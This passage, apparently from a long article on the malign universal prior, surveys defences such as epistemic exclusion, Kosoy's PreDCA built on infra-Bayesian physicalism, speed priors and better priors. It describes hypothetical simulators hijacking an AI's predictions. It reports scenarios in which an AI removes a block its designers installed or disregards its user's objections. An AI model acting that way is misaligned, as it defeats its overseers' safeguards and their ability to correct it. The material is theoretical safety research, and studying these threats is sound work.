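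The argument from stakes shows which AIs this method could control. An AI that has a small task, or that values only its own reward, may behave well because it is 99% sure that someone is watching and will reward it. An AI that wants to influence as much of the universe as possible will compare 0.99 with 10,000 and do as it likes. The method would therefore be least reliable for the most ambitious AIs. It also requires the AI to guess that the simulators want what its designers want, whereas Matolcsi's Oracle guesses that they want something else.

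Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, value porosity, and utility diversification*, discussed giving an AI goals that would make it want to follow the instructions of hypothetical superintelligences elsewhere, in the hope that some of them would be friendly to humans. He also discussed how to combine their instructions and how to filter for the friendly ones. Designers who used this "Hail Mary" approach would deliberately create the influence that the other proposals try to prevent. They would also face much the same specification problem, because they would have to define which distant minds the AI should follow.

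### Barring the subject from the AI's thoughts

An AI that never thought about distant minds wouldn't have to decide whether to obey simulators. It would also never consider that the person it was learning from might be Mu's impostor, so this defence, unlike the argument from stakes, could protect an AI that was still learning its values. Yudkowsky advises keeping limited AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences, which would require a hypothetical limitation that Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes. The AI would either not model some part of physical or mathematical reality, or model it only in a restricted way that made its predictions less accurate. The limitation would also have to be reflectively stable, meaning that the AI wouldn't want to remove it when it examined or improved itself.

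According to the page, nobody had yet investigated how to do this in a reflectively stable way. It is hard to leave out one fact because facts are connected. An AI that is very good at predicting everything except what is in your basement will tend to build something that isn't technically a model of the basement but does the same job, because it needs this to predict things like your electricity bill or what you carry up the stairs.

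The page also gives a mathematical example. Suppose the designers want a good mathematician that doesn't know whether 333 is prime. They would have to stop it from noticing that the digits add up to 9, which shows that 333 is divisible by 9. They would also have to decide what happens when someone asks it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1).

Thoughts about distant minds have similar connections. An AI that understands evolution, computers and the size of the universe has most of what it needs to infer that other civilisations might run simulations. If the AI uses a mixture of programs to make predictions, the designers would also have to prevent those programs from containing distant agents, even if the AI never thought about them explicitly. To do that, the designers would again have to identify which hypotheses to exclude.

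*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that even a successful block might not last. In its example, an AI has learned to care about humanity but can't assume that its apparent makers are human. When it tries to check, it notices that it can't think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values. It may correctly guess that its makers added the block to protect it. But distant superintelligences might instead have captured it, posed as its makers, and added the block to avoid discovery. The AI feels obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

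The post's author admits that this is one scenario and that it is open to many obvious objections. For example, an AI with a complete block couldn't suspect distant superintelligences of having installed it. The scenario therefore needs a block that leaks, though the basement example gives some reason to expect leaks. It also needs an AI that wants to remove the block, which means the designers failed to make the exclusion reflectively stable. The author would prefer to align the AI's "logical immune system", its own way of dealing with distant manipulators, but has no idea how to do this.

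Arbital's page gives somewhat more reason for hope about partial exclusions. Designers who want to keep an AI from modelling alien superintelligences may not need to make it completely ignorant of them while keeping its other predictions perfect. Some practical level of ignorance might be enough, and they may be able to accept worse predictions in neighbouring subjects. An AI that knows other civilisations are possible, but can't estimate what any of them would want from it, has no instructions from them to follow. Worse predictions about distant galaxies would probably matter very little for an AI that does one limited task under human supervision.

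## Identifying the user by who caused the AI to exist

An AI that is free to think about distant simulators could use its conclusions to recognise and reject hypotheses that involve them. Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for doing this is precursor detection, classification and assistance (PreDCA). For each hypothesis about the world, the AI works out which agents could have prevented the AI from existing. If one of them is an alien simulator, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it looks for its user among them and adopts the user's goals.

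This works only if the AI can find agents in its hypotheses, but the programs in the universal prior don't label any. PreDCA depends on the theory Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which uses a different kind of hypothesis.

### Sets of distributions in place of one

In an infra-Bayesian theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. Using a set lets a hypothesis leave a question completely open, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy with the best expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

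Suppose an agent sees a sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a rule it can learn, and the odd-numbered bits come from something too complicated for it to model. A bet on the next even bit pays $10 and has a 90% chance of winning under every distribution in the set. A bet on the next odd bit pays $30, but under some distributions in the set it always loses. The worst-case expected payoff is $9 for the even bit and $0 for the odd bit, so the agent bets on the even bit.

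Kosoy explained the advantage to Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. An ordinary Bayesian agent could treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses, but if they aren't fair, the mistake can also stop it from learning the rule for the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent gets at least its worst-case result whenever the truth lies somewhere in its set. It can also leave open what programs will output, including its own, and the theory relies on this.

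### Which programs a world runs

A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside, without mentioning anyone's observations. It covers two things together:

- Φ is the set of possible physical states or histories. Each hypothesis can choose its own terms for these, such as particles, fields or tennis balls.
- Γ is the set of possible facts about computation. One element of Γ is a complete list of what every program outputs.

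The hypothesis, Θ, is a set of distributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a list from Γ and x is a physical state from Φ. Usually y and x are connected. For example, if a computer on Maria's desk multiplies 37 by 41, what its screen shows depends on the multiplication program's output.

This connection gives a test for whether a world runs a program. We suppose the program outputs 0, then suppose it outputs 1, and compare the resulting physical worlds. If they are the same, we have no reason to think the world runs the program, but if they have nothing in common, the world must be running it.

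The bridge transform applies this test to all programs at once. It adds a third item, α, to each pair. This is the set of lists in Γ that are compatible with the facts about computation that the physical world records. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed hypothesis if it meets two conditions:

1. The actual list y is always in α.
2. Take any rule that replaces each list with another, apply it to y, and keep only the cases in which the new list is still in α. With α then ignored, what remains must belong to Θ.

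(Throwing cases away leaves probabilities that add up to less than one, so Kosoy and Appel's sets also include these reduced distributions.) The second condition means that facts about computation that the physical world doesn't record can change freely without any change in that world.

For example, suppose a hypothesis leaves open whether a certain program outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, a lamp is red with 90% probability and green with 10%. If it outputs 1, the lamp is red with 30% probability and green with 70%. The two distributions share 30% for red and 10% for green, and in that 40% the lamp's color may not depend on the program. The other 60% does depend on the output, so the world runs the program with at least 60% probability.

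The result is only a lower limit because the transform can never establish that a program isn't running. A more detailed description of the same world might reveal the program running in details the first description left out.

The test also works only if the hypothesis leaves the program's output open. A reasoner that has a single distribution and is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has no other answer to compare with that one. Kosoy has said that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform gives roughly the useless result that every program is always running.

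### How the AI finds itself

The AI knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and outputs the next action. To test a hypothesis, it looks for places where the world runs this program and checks what inputs the program receives there.

In Kosoy's example, the AI supposes that its program would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, and then supposes that it would raise its right hand instead. If the physical world described by a hypothesis differs between the two cases, that world runs the AI's program with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the AI will see one. If the AI has seen a red room but the hypothesized world never runs its program on that input, the hypothesis is wrong.

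The hypothesis therefore doesn't need a bridge rule specifying which camera or keyboard supplies the AI's data. That rule is the part of the description that attackers shorten by simulating the AI from its own point of view. The AI also starts out knowing that its data reach something that runs its program, so it gives no weight to the dust clouds in Wyeth's diagnosis as possible sources.

As an invented example, suppose our laws take 200 bits to specify and the bridge rule for the AI's camera takes 300. The attackers' laws take 210 bits, but their output channel and choice of target take only 190. The true hypothesis then takes 500 bits and the simulation hypothesis 400, so the odds are 2^100 to 1 in favour of the simulation. Kosoy used the same 100-bit difference as an example in the interview. Without bridge rules, the true hypothesis takes 200 bits and the simulation 210, which makes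 the true one 1,024 times as probable.

If the attackers' laws took 190 bits instead, the simulation would still be favored by 1,024 to 1. Physicalism removes the attackers' advantage in describing the observer, but not any advantage they get from having simpler laws. Kosoy and Appel therefore claim only that malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely. They expect this to be enough for methods in which the AI acts only when its leading hypotheses agree. Kosoy had objected that such methods can ignore the true hypothesis if it has very little weight, and physicalism is meant to give it more.

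Physicalism also removes any advantage from running many copies, because all that matters is whether a world runs the AI's program on a given input. Kosoy rejects counting copies because nobody can say where one ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear how to count one machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors. Wei Dai's trillion simulated planets would therefore have no more weight than a single one.

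The same rule also seems to help attackers target many AIs at once. Under the universal prior, attackers who divide their output among 2^50 streams incur a penalty of about 50 bits. But under physicalism, a universe in which they simulate 2^50 different AIs counts in full for each AI, because the only test is whether that AI's own program runs there.

Physicalism also makes it harder for a hypothesis to predict a strange event at a chosen moment. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera, so that every pixel turns black. If the AI's hypotheses are about its own observations, adding the rule "after all the pixels go black, the laws of physics change" takes very few bits, because black pixels are simple to describe in those terms. A hypothesis that describes the world from outside would need many more bits, because the rule would have to pick out one camera among all the objects in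 the universe.

In her interview with Filan, Kosoy added the caveat that an AI that starts with hypotheses about its own observations, and has a computer to experiment with, might discover physicalism for itself. AIXI couldn't, because the physicalist hypothesis includes the agent's source code, and AIXI has no finite source code. If some practical designs can discover it, they might become less vulnerable without anyone building physicalism in.

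### Precursors

PreDCA uses the bridge transform to find the programs a world runs, then has to identify which are agents. Kosoy and Appel measure a program's intelligence relative to a goal by how rarely a randomly drawn policy would achieve that goal at least as well. If only one random policy in a million does at least as well as Maria at keeping her garden alive, but about half do at least as well as she does at making the street noisy, gardening is a much better account of what she wants. The AI can use this measure to pick out agents and estimate their goals.

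The AI then looks for its precursors. Let G be the AI, H another agent and Θ a hypothesis. H is a precursor of G in Θ if there is some policy σ such that, if H followed σ, the world would never run G's program.

The definition of a precursor covers anyone who could have prevented the AI from existing, which is a much larger group than the people who built it. Maria is a precursor because she could have left the computer switched off. Her grandmother is one because she could have decided not to have children. A burglar who could have stolen the computer before the launch is also a precursor, even if he knew nothing about the AI.

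An agent that exists only because of what the AI does can't be a precursor. The AI looks for precursors without assuming any policy of its own, so nothing guarantees that such an agent's program runs. The AI therefore can't create someone who is easy to please and treat that person as its user. It also can't change Maria's personality and serve the new version of her, because only Maria as she was before the change is a precursor.

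QACI's filter on the order of events accepts simulations in universes that never contained an original Earth. PreDCA can reject them because the simulators could have chosen not to run the AI.

### Classification, the user and assistance

The AI next sorts the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. Kosoy wants a classifier that does three things:

- It classes humans as benign.
- It finds at least one malign precursor in most malign simulation hypotheses, counting them by their probability.
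- It classes the nonhuman agents in our real past, such as animals and earlier AI systems, as irrelevant.

The evidence could include each precursor's intelligence and computing power, a rough model of humans from neuroscience, and whatever we know about other AIs. The AI discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

In the original version, the AI then followed some combination of the goals of all its human precursors. Since these would include everyone's ancestors, and perhaps some earlier hominids, Kosoy added a way to pick out the user by how closely an agent is causally connected to the AI. The AI imagines taking a random action and measures how much the agent's observations would reveal about it. If the AI displays one of eight symbols at random and Maria can read it, her observations carry three bits of information about its choice. The AI also applies the same kind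 of test to how much its own observations reveal about Maria's actions.

The user is the precursor who completes this loop soonest. Maria might read a message and type an answer within ten seconds. A manager who reads a daily log takes a day, and a civilisation four light-years away takes at least eight years. The loop is weaker in the direction from Maria to the AI, because she can see everything on the screen but the AI's sensors can't detect every signal in her nerves. Kosoy suggested setting a time limit so short that only the user could complete the loop, and choosing the agent with the strongest connection within that limit.

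Finally, the AI acts on the user's goals. If several hypotheses remain, it puts the goals they imply on a common scale and combines them. Alternatively, it could choose a policy by a vote among the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. Maria's behaviour won't fit any goal perfectly, so several goals may fit it about equally well. Kosoy thought the AI could choose among them arbitrarily or cautiously, but Mindermann and Armstrong's result casts doubt on whether the choice is harmless.

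The following table applies the steps to one honest hypothesis and one in which Mu simulates Maria's office.

| Step | Honest world | Simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI | Its program runs on the computer in Maria's office | Its program runs on Mu's computer, in a simulated office |
| Find precursors | Maria, her colleagues, their ancestors and earlier software agents | Simulated versions of these, and Mu |
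| Classify them | The humans are benign and the software is irrelevant | The same, except that Mu is malign |
| Keep or discard | Keep | Discard |
| Find the user | Maria, who answers within seconds | Not needed |
| Assist | Pursue Maria's goals | Not needed |

In PreDCA, the AI can try to tell a human from Mu's impostor by examining whatever is running the simulation, as well as the figure at the desk. The hypothesis must contain whatever is running the simulation, however convincing the figure is.

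Kosoy hoped that the same filter would catch mesa-optimizers, which are parts of a learned system that pursue their own goals. In her design, the AI learns hypotheses and then calculates its actions from them. A mesa-optimizer could therefore arise only inside a hypothesis, and a plausible physicalist hypothesis containing one would look like a malign simulation.

### Gaps in the proposal

The definition of a precursor fails when a hypothesis already implies that H creates G. In this theory, supposing something means keeping only the distributions in which it is true. If Maria switches on the AI in every distribution in the set, supposing that she doesn't leaves no distributions, so the AI can't check what the world would run without her. An agent can safely leave its own future actions open, but Kosoy acknowledged that it can't safely assume its hypotheses leave everyone else's open.

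Kosoy's proposed repair uses coarser hypotheses. A coarsening of Θ contains all of Θ's distributions and some others, so it leaves more open. For example, the hypothesis "Maria switches on the AI at nine o'clock" has a coarsening in which she may or may not switch it on. The AI would combine all the coarsenings of Θ into one hypothesis, weighted by simplicity, then suppose that Maria leaves the computer off and rescale the result. If one of the simpler coarsenings leaves her decision open, the AI can identify her as a precursor. This is reasonable, but it makes the list of precursors depend on which coarsenings have short descriptions, and Kosoy hasn't shown that these will always leave the right decisions open.

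Kosoy's main concern was that the definition might have larger conceptual holes, and backup simulators may be one. Suppose two civilisations in the same universe, with different programs, each simulate the AI, and neither would stop if the other did. If either stopped, the universe would still run the AI's program, so neither is a precursor under the definition as stated. The AI would find no malign agent and would keep the hypothesis. Applying the definition to groups of agents might fix this, but would also lengthen the list of precursors.

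Nobody has built the classifier. Kosoy had no concrete plan for it and said it needed knowledge from outside computer science. It would also have to reject simulators who are human or very like humans. In Christiano's story the attackers are our descendants, and a classifier that accepts all humans would accept them. As with any filter on hypotheses, the classifier has to be better the further ahead the attackers start. Physicalism reduces their lead, which makes the classifier's task easier.

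The AI's own computer is another route for attack. A hypothesis might lead the AI to run a calculation that takes over the machine, for example by exploiting a hardware fault. Kosoy answered that the AI discards malign hypotheses before it acts on them, so they never lead it to run such a calculation. But the AI has to do some computing just to examine a hypothesis. She assumed that its core processor is too weak to produce an attack on its own and that the danger comes from a larger external computer. She hoped to give the AI a prior on which the vast majority of programs are harmless to run on that computer, so that it would neither run programs recklessly nor refuse to run any.

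Once the AI is confident that it has found its user, it will defer to her only as far as its estimate of her goals requires. If it has made a mistake about Maria, her objections may not stop it. Kosoy listed this as a weakness, but thought that good enough tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

### The agreement conjecture

Kosoy later suggested that PreDCA might be safe even without the classifier. Her reasoning starts from Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Under this theorem, two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior must assign the same probability to a claim if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

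The Holy One and the milkmaid escape this theorem because each has a prior about their own observations, so their priors differ. Physicalist reasoners have hypotheses about the same outside world. Kosoy conjectured that two of them, such as an AI and its user, would come to hold compatible beliefs if:

- they live in the same physical universe
- each can see what the other sees
- neither has a privileged place in that universe
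- they start from similar priors
- perhaps, they have similar goals

A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely has to include what Maria does and how she responds to the AI, so it must contain a detailed simulation of Maria. If the AI has good reason to believe that it lives in this simulation, Maria has good reason to believe that she does too.

The AI would then keep only hypotheses that contain Maria, that connect her to the AI as its user, and that she should also find plausible. Even if one of these involved a simulator, the AI would still identify Maria as its user and pursue her goals, though the simulator might affect what the AI expected to happen. The argument from stakes, which requires fixed values, could then apply.

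The word "indefinitely" matters because an attacker only has to fool the AI until it does something irreversible. An attacker could save computing power by using a crude model of Maria that fails a month later. Kosoy recognised this problem and suggested that the AI might have to accept coarsely simulated agents as possible users. The condition about privileged places is also doubtful, since attackers have much more reason to simulate a powerful AI than an ordinary person.

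If the condition about similar goals is necessary, the argument may be circular. The AI is supposed to adopt Maria's goals because its beliefs agree with hers, but the theorem would guarantee that agreement only if they already had similar goals. Kosoy accepted that this might make the idea "a useless tautology". She also saw a possible solution by analogy with FairBots, simple programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Each FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows both proofs to succeed even though the reasoning looks circular. Nobody has shown that a similar argument works for shared goals.

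The agreement theorem itself is also unproved. When Filan asked about future work, Kosoy described it as something she conjectured was provable.

### A published critique and Kosoy's replies

A critic who had written a summary of PreDCA argued that the bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs a world has information about, rather than the programs the world runs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms, and another searches for a model that would prove them consistent. If one succeeds, the other can't. A world that runs only the first therefore also contains information about the second, and the transform may count both as running.

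In the discussion that followed, the critic applied this to finding people, imagining a program that simulates a person in a room who gets a shock if a computer finds a contradiction. The program outputs whether the person screams. A plain search for a model has exactly the opposite output, so a world that runs only the search might seem to contain the person. Kosoy replied that the simulated person produces many outputs besides the scream, and that running only the search gives no information about those, so the transform won't find a person there. The critic accepted this.

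The critic mainly worried that PreDCA still has to search an enormous range of hypotheses, with imperfect filters to remove the dangerous ones. Attackers might resemble humans closely enough to fit any model of human thought we could build. Kosoy answered that she no longer thought such a model was necessary, because of the agreement conjecture and the method for detecting users. In the newer version, any agent close enough to the AI counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't contain exactly one user.

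They then discussed whether a simulator could exploit this rule. Mu can read the simulated AI's output before the simulated Maria sees it, and could respond while her world is paused. If Mu gets close enough to count as a user, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it, unless Mu can also push Maria out of range. Kosoy argued that Mu can't, because the simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including Maria's responses to the AI. The critic suggested that Mu could add small delays in places the AI hadn't measured precisely, such as parts of Maria's brain. Kosoy replied that a small delay would still leave Maria within range. She was more concerned about a model of Maria so crude that it wouldn't register as an agent, and thought dealing with it would probably need more of the mathematics.

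The critic also doubted that any training procedure could guarantee safety against so many possible attacks. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where protocols resist every attack within their assumptions, although the number of possible attacks is vast. This shows that variety alone doesn't make a defence impossible, and the critic agreed. But a cryptographic proof relies on explicit assumptions about what the attacker can do, and PreDCA doesn't yet have a theorem with such assumptions.

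In a separate exchange, a questioner asked whether a mesa-optimizer could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, where no filter on hypotheses would find it. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm that, as a mathematical fact, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. She makes a weaker claim in her notes on learning in infra-Bayesian physicalism, where she accepts that an agent can't in general learn which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because of "traps", actions whose consequences it can't undo. The notes focus instead on learning facts about computation. An acausal attacker wants the AI to make an irreversible decision, so an algorithm that converges only after many safe trials would not be enough.

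The critique also objected to the theory's monotonicity principle, which requires a physicalist agent never to prefer that a program not run. The principle follows from the bridge transform, which can't rule out that a program is running. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it would always have to assume that any program it disliked was running. Under this principle, a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome. More generally, no agent that follows the principle can treat a world full of suffering as worse than no world at all, though many people would.

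Kosoy and Appel considered an AI that learns a user's goals and then applies them under this restriction. It might choose wrongly between destroying everything and something even worse, or create several disconnected worlds of which only some are good. They thought the AI would rarely face that choice and would usually have no reason to create such worlds, but they called for a more careful analysis.

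### Physicalist Superimitation and later work

In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems and no new problems. She considered the monotonicity principle the strongest objection to the theory, because every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. She still called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew.

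*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation and described it as a "hypothesized alignment protocol" meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them.

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gave new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement, which the paper calls the biggest limitation of the earlier theory. This addresses the objection about preferences. The classifier and the agreement theorem are separate problems that remain unsolved.

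Kosoy now leads this work at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy's request for money to hire a third researcher there, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing. It describes Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach" to a protocol that researchers could prove effective under clear assumptions.

The more recent name "computational superimitation" (COSI) seems to refer to a successor. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* objects that COSI rests on assumptions that very few people understand well enough to question. It also expresses the hope that Kosoy and Appel won't decide on their own that they have solved alignment and then try to build a superintelligence.

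Kosoy, answering for herself and CORAL, said she hopes to build one based on COSI or something developed from it, but only after much more work on the theory. She also wants first to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, check them against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test scaled-down models with tools for inspecting their reasoning. Her last condition is that waiting for stronger evidence has become infeasible because other projects are about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to agree on a pause. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to CORAL. Without one, she would not commit to waiting for academic consensus, which she thinks will never come.

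## Limited computation, other priors and learned predictors

Kosoy's proposals, like the argument they answer, concern idealised reasoners, but any AI that someone builds will have limited time and memory. A simple way to approximate the universal prior is to list every program up to some length, run each for a fixed number of steps, and add up the weights of those that output the data. A machine that carries out 10^18 steps a second for a century gets through about 3 × 10^27 steps, or one for each atom in 30 litres of water. If a program needs more steps than that before agents evolve and write something, it contributes nothing to the sum. (Some cellular automata might produce agents sooner, but nobody has a good estimate.)

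Agents in a slow universe could still matter if someone with vastly more computing power runs the agents' program to the end, or if an AI reasons about the program's output without running it, which is the case Christiano had in mind. Either way, the agents have to work out how the predictor will use what they write.

### Whether attackers can understand the predictor

*Malign Prior Arguments* lists a 2024 post in which the forum writer nostalgebraist doubted that agents elsewhere could carry out such an attack. The agents live in a computable universe, so they can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only study people who use some computable substitute for it.

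One difficulty is that the substitute matters to the agents only if it might run the program that generates their own universe. When they simulate a world where someone uses it, the simulation contains a predictor, which contains a copy of their universe, which contains the same simulation again. Each level runs more slowly than the one around it. Suppose a millionth of the computing in the agents' universe goes to the simulated world, a millionth of that world's computing goes to the predictor, and a thousandth of the predictor's time goes to the agents' program. The copy then advances one step for every 10^15 steps of the agents' universe, so when their universe is 10^20 steps old, the copy has reached only step 100,000.

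By the time the agents see the predictor read an output from the copy, the corresponding moment in their own history is long past. They can guess that the predictor will read from the same channel again. But to decide what to write on it, they would have to forecast events in the predictor's world that their simulation won't reach for a very long time.

The other difficulty is that people who need answers will prefer a predictor that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates an entire universe before producing any useful output is very slow. On this view, agents can influence the universal prior but can't understand it well enough to use that influence, and they have no influence over the practical predictors they can understand.

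nostalgebraist saw a more general puzzle behind both difficulties. If one candidate in a search understands the whole search well enough to steer it, the other candidates seem unnecessary, because we could just ask that one what the search would find. The attack needs a gap between the computing power it takes to run a predictor and the power it takes to steer one.

### Steering a predictor without running it

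A commenter replied that such gaps are common. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how the government will decide which expert to trust, and can exploit the other nine's weaknesses, without copying the government or the other experts. Similarly, someone who knows that a bank checks every transfer above $10,000 can send $9,900 to avoid the check without running the bank's software.

Another participant objected that the other nine experts can make the same guesses, so each expert must reason about the others. The commenter answered that this makes the panel a game, and some people play such games better than others.

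A third participant suggested a way to avoid modelling the other players' minds. In the participant's example, several people have to find the volume of a pyramid, and each knows different measurements. Anyone good at geometry can work out from the measurements alone who can find the exact volume and who can only set limits on it. This assumes that everyone is perfectly skilled at geometry. The participant thought agents might use similarly abstract reasoning to predict what other civilisations would do, but called the idea speculative.

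These examples make it plausible that steering a predictor can take far less computation than running it. But agents also have to predict a particular camera's data to keep their weight until an important decision comes up, and the examples don't show that they could. Abstract reasoning may be enough to work out what kinds of predictor people build, but predicting the exact bits from one camera may require a detailed simulation.

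The same discussion also took up a common shortcut in this kind of theory, which is to treat the agents as if they could compute the universal prior exactly and assume that a good approximation would give nearly the same result. nostalgebraist compared this to ignoring viscosity when calculating the airflow around a wing. Air has very little viscosity, but a calculation that leaves it out misses the thin layer of slow air around the wing and gets the forces on the wing wrong. Approximating the prior might change the result just as drastically, because the agents' approximation contains agents who use a further, perhaps coarser, approximation, and so on.

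The first commenter accepted that the malign prior argument would fail if this comparison were right, but thought it probably wasn't. A chess program, for example, has to consider how its opponent will reason about the program's next move, yet it can play quite well even if it treats all moves beyond a certain depth as random. The commenter was not extremely confident that the agents' problem resembled the chess program's.

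They also discussed reflective oracles, a mathematical device that programs can use to predict systems that contain them. The oracle avoids paradox by giving random answers where necessary. For example, if a civilisation looks up its own next action and always does the opposite, the only consistent answer is a coin toss. One participant suspected that agents who tried to send a message through such a system would send only noise. The commenter disagreed, arguing that if the oracle's prediction reduces 2^100 possible actions to two, it has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. But nothing in the set-up determines which of the two will happen, so the agents may not be able to choose it. Both wanted a mathematical model of the situation, but neither had one.

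### Penalties for running time

A prior that favours fast programs is often called a speed prior. One simple version divides each program's weight by its running time:

weight(p) = 2^−|p| / t(p)

Here t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. Doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit of code.

This penalty does less to rule out simulated universes than it seems to, because the true explanation also takes many steps to compute. Suppose computing our history up to the camera's recording takes 10^120 steps, which gives the true explanation a penalty of 399 bits. If attackers use a billionth of their universe's steps to simulate ours exactly, their program takes 10^129 steps, and its penalty is only 30 bits larger. That difference would cancel the anthropic update at Xu's lowest estimate, but not a much larger update.

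The penalty could even help the attackers. If they found shortcuts that predicted the camera without simulating everything, their universe might need only 10^100 steps in total. Their penalty would then be 332 bits, about 66 bits less than the true explanation's. A program that used the same shortcuts without any agents would be faster still, but its code would have to include the shortcuts. The commenter who gave the example of the experts argued that no agent inside a hypothesis could outperform a predictor that already used its computing power as efficiently as possible, but that the predictors people build are usually less efficient.

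A strict limit on running time excludes the attackers, but it also excludes the true explanation. With a limit of 3 × 10^27 steps, no program that simulates a universe as large as ours atom by atom will finish.

Even the milder penalty may exclude it. The obvious exact method for simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer takes about twice as many steps for each additional two-state particle, so a thousand such particles would add roughly 1,000 bits to the penalty. A camera contains vastly more particles. Unless much faster methods exist, a reasoner with this prior would start out almost certain that quantum mechanics is not exactly true, and would consider large quantum computers very unlikely to work.

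If the running-time penalty leaves a rough statistical model of typing as the AI's best explanation, that may not matter when the AI only has to predict Maria's next keystroke. But an AI that takes its goals from whoever typed the messages has to find Maria in its explanation. A statistical model of typing doesn't contain her, so the penalty would have removed her along with the attacker.

People avoid this problem because they can believe a theory without running it. The same commenter observed that theories of physics can take enormously long to compute. An AI that reasons about slow hypotheses without running them can keep quantum mechanics, but it can also keep the hypothesis that a slow universe contains simulators.

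### Approximations that never agree

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the philosopher Sven Neth shows how two groups of designers could try to approximate the same universal prior and end up with systems that disagree permanently. For any computable predictor p, Putnam's method produces a computable sequence D on which p never gives the next bit a probability above one half. p therefore assigns probability zero to the entire infinite sequence. A different approximation, p′, can give D a positive probability.

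For example, let p′ follow p with a weight of 99% and predict D with a weight of 1%. If the data follow D, p always gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, so each new bit at least halves the weight of the part that follows p relative to the part that predicts D. After 20 bits, the part that predicts D is ahead by more than 10,000 to 1, and p′ is nearly certain of every later bit.

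Neth combines this with a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart about two reasoners who see the same evidence. If the first gives positive probability to something to which the second gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two of them polarising, meaning that their largest disagreement about any event approaches the maximum possible. In the example, p′ initially gives polarisation a probability of at least 1%.

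Designers could prevent it by accepting only approximations that agree on which sequences have probability zero. But every computable predictor gives some computable sequence probability zero, so the designers would be ruling out certain patterns before seeing any data, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

This result weakens any direct inference from the universal prior to a real system. Even if someone proved that the universal prior was malign, one approximation might give simulation hypotheses a large weight while another gave them hardly any, and more data wouldn't necessarily bring the two together. A proof that the universal prior was safe would be just as hard to apply to a real system. Neth considers the reply that an AI could hold the universal prior as its real beliefs and use an approximation only to calculate them. He doubts that a physical system can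 have beliefs it can't compute. If he is right, an attacker has to target the particular approximation the AI runs.

### Starting with a better prior

Designers have to replace the universal prior with something, so they could choose a substitute that gives attackers less of an advantage. Christiano considered many ways to limit the damage from a bad prior, but became most interested in giving the system a better one.

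He thought that agents gain weight because they can work out a better prior than the one they appear in. Before seeing any data, an agent can consider only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its choices matter. A prior over random programs doesn't do this, so a program containing an agent with a better prior can predict better than a direct description of the world.

Suppose the true explanation takes 500 bits under the system's prior and 250 bits under a more sensible one. If it takes 100 bits to specify agents who use the sensible prior, their explanation takes 100 + 250 = 350 bits, 150 fewer than the true one. But if the system starts with the sensible prior, the true explanation takes only 250 bits. The agents' explanation still takes about 350, 100 more than the true one, because their prior no longer gives them an advantage.

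The better prior only has to be good enough, by standards we would endorse, that the system couldn't use its available computing power to find one that would predictably do better. Nobody can write down such a prior, so Christiano wanted the system to learn it. He thought this looked feasible enough to be "plan A", but he offered no proof it would work.

The method assumes that the prior we would endorse doesn't favour simulators. Christiano thought that the vast majority of people like us are in simulations if we simply count people, but that the answer is unclear if we weight them more realistically. If a sensible prior also puts most copies of an AI in simulations, learning that prior would remove the attackers' unfair advantage, but Matolcsi's argument would still apply.

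Kosoy's "atheist prior" would exclude simulation hypotheses from the start. An AI with this prior could still believe that simulators exist somewhere, but could never believe that they were producing its own observations. The exclusion would do no harm if the AI wasn't in a simulation. If it was, its hypotheses would not include the truth, and it might make bad predictions indefinitely. By the argument from stakes, that would usually be an acceptable loss.

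An atheist prior would also protect an AI that is learning its values, but like other filters, it needs a definition of a simulation hypothesis, which does not yet exist. A running-time penalty would be a crude substitute, with the side effects already described. PreDCA is more selective but still lacks a classifier.

### A prior over what the user believes

Tamsin Leake, whose QACI proposal depends heavily on the choice of prior, looked for one that doesn't consist of programs. The idea came from a hypothetical chatbot that tries to output what its user would want to say after very long reflection. The chatbot needs a model of the user, but the model doesn't have to be an exact copy, as long as the modelled person would cooperate with the real one by trying to help her rather than take over her chatbot.

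Leake proposed to describe the user by her epistemic state, meaning the probabilities she gives to various statements at each point in the conversation. The prior would rank possible epistemic states using several kinds of constraint:

- The user is certain of a few basic logical truths.
- Without other information, her probability for a statement tends to be near one half.
- Her beliefs tend to stay the same from one moment to the next.
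- They are pulled towards logical consistency, but don't have to reach it.
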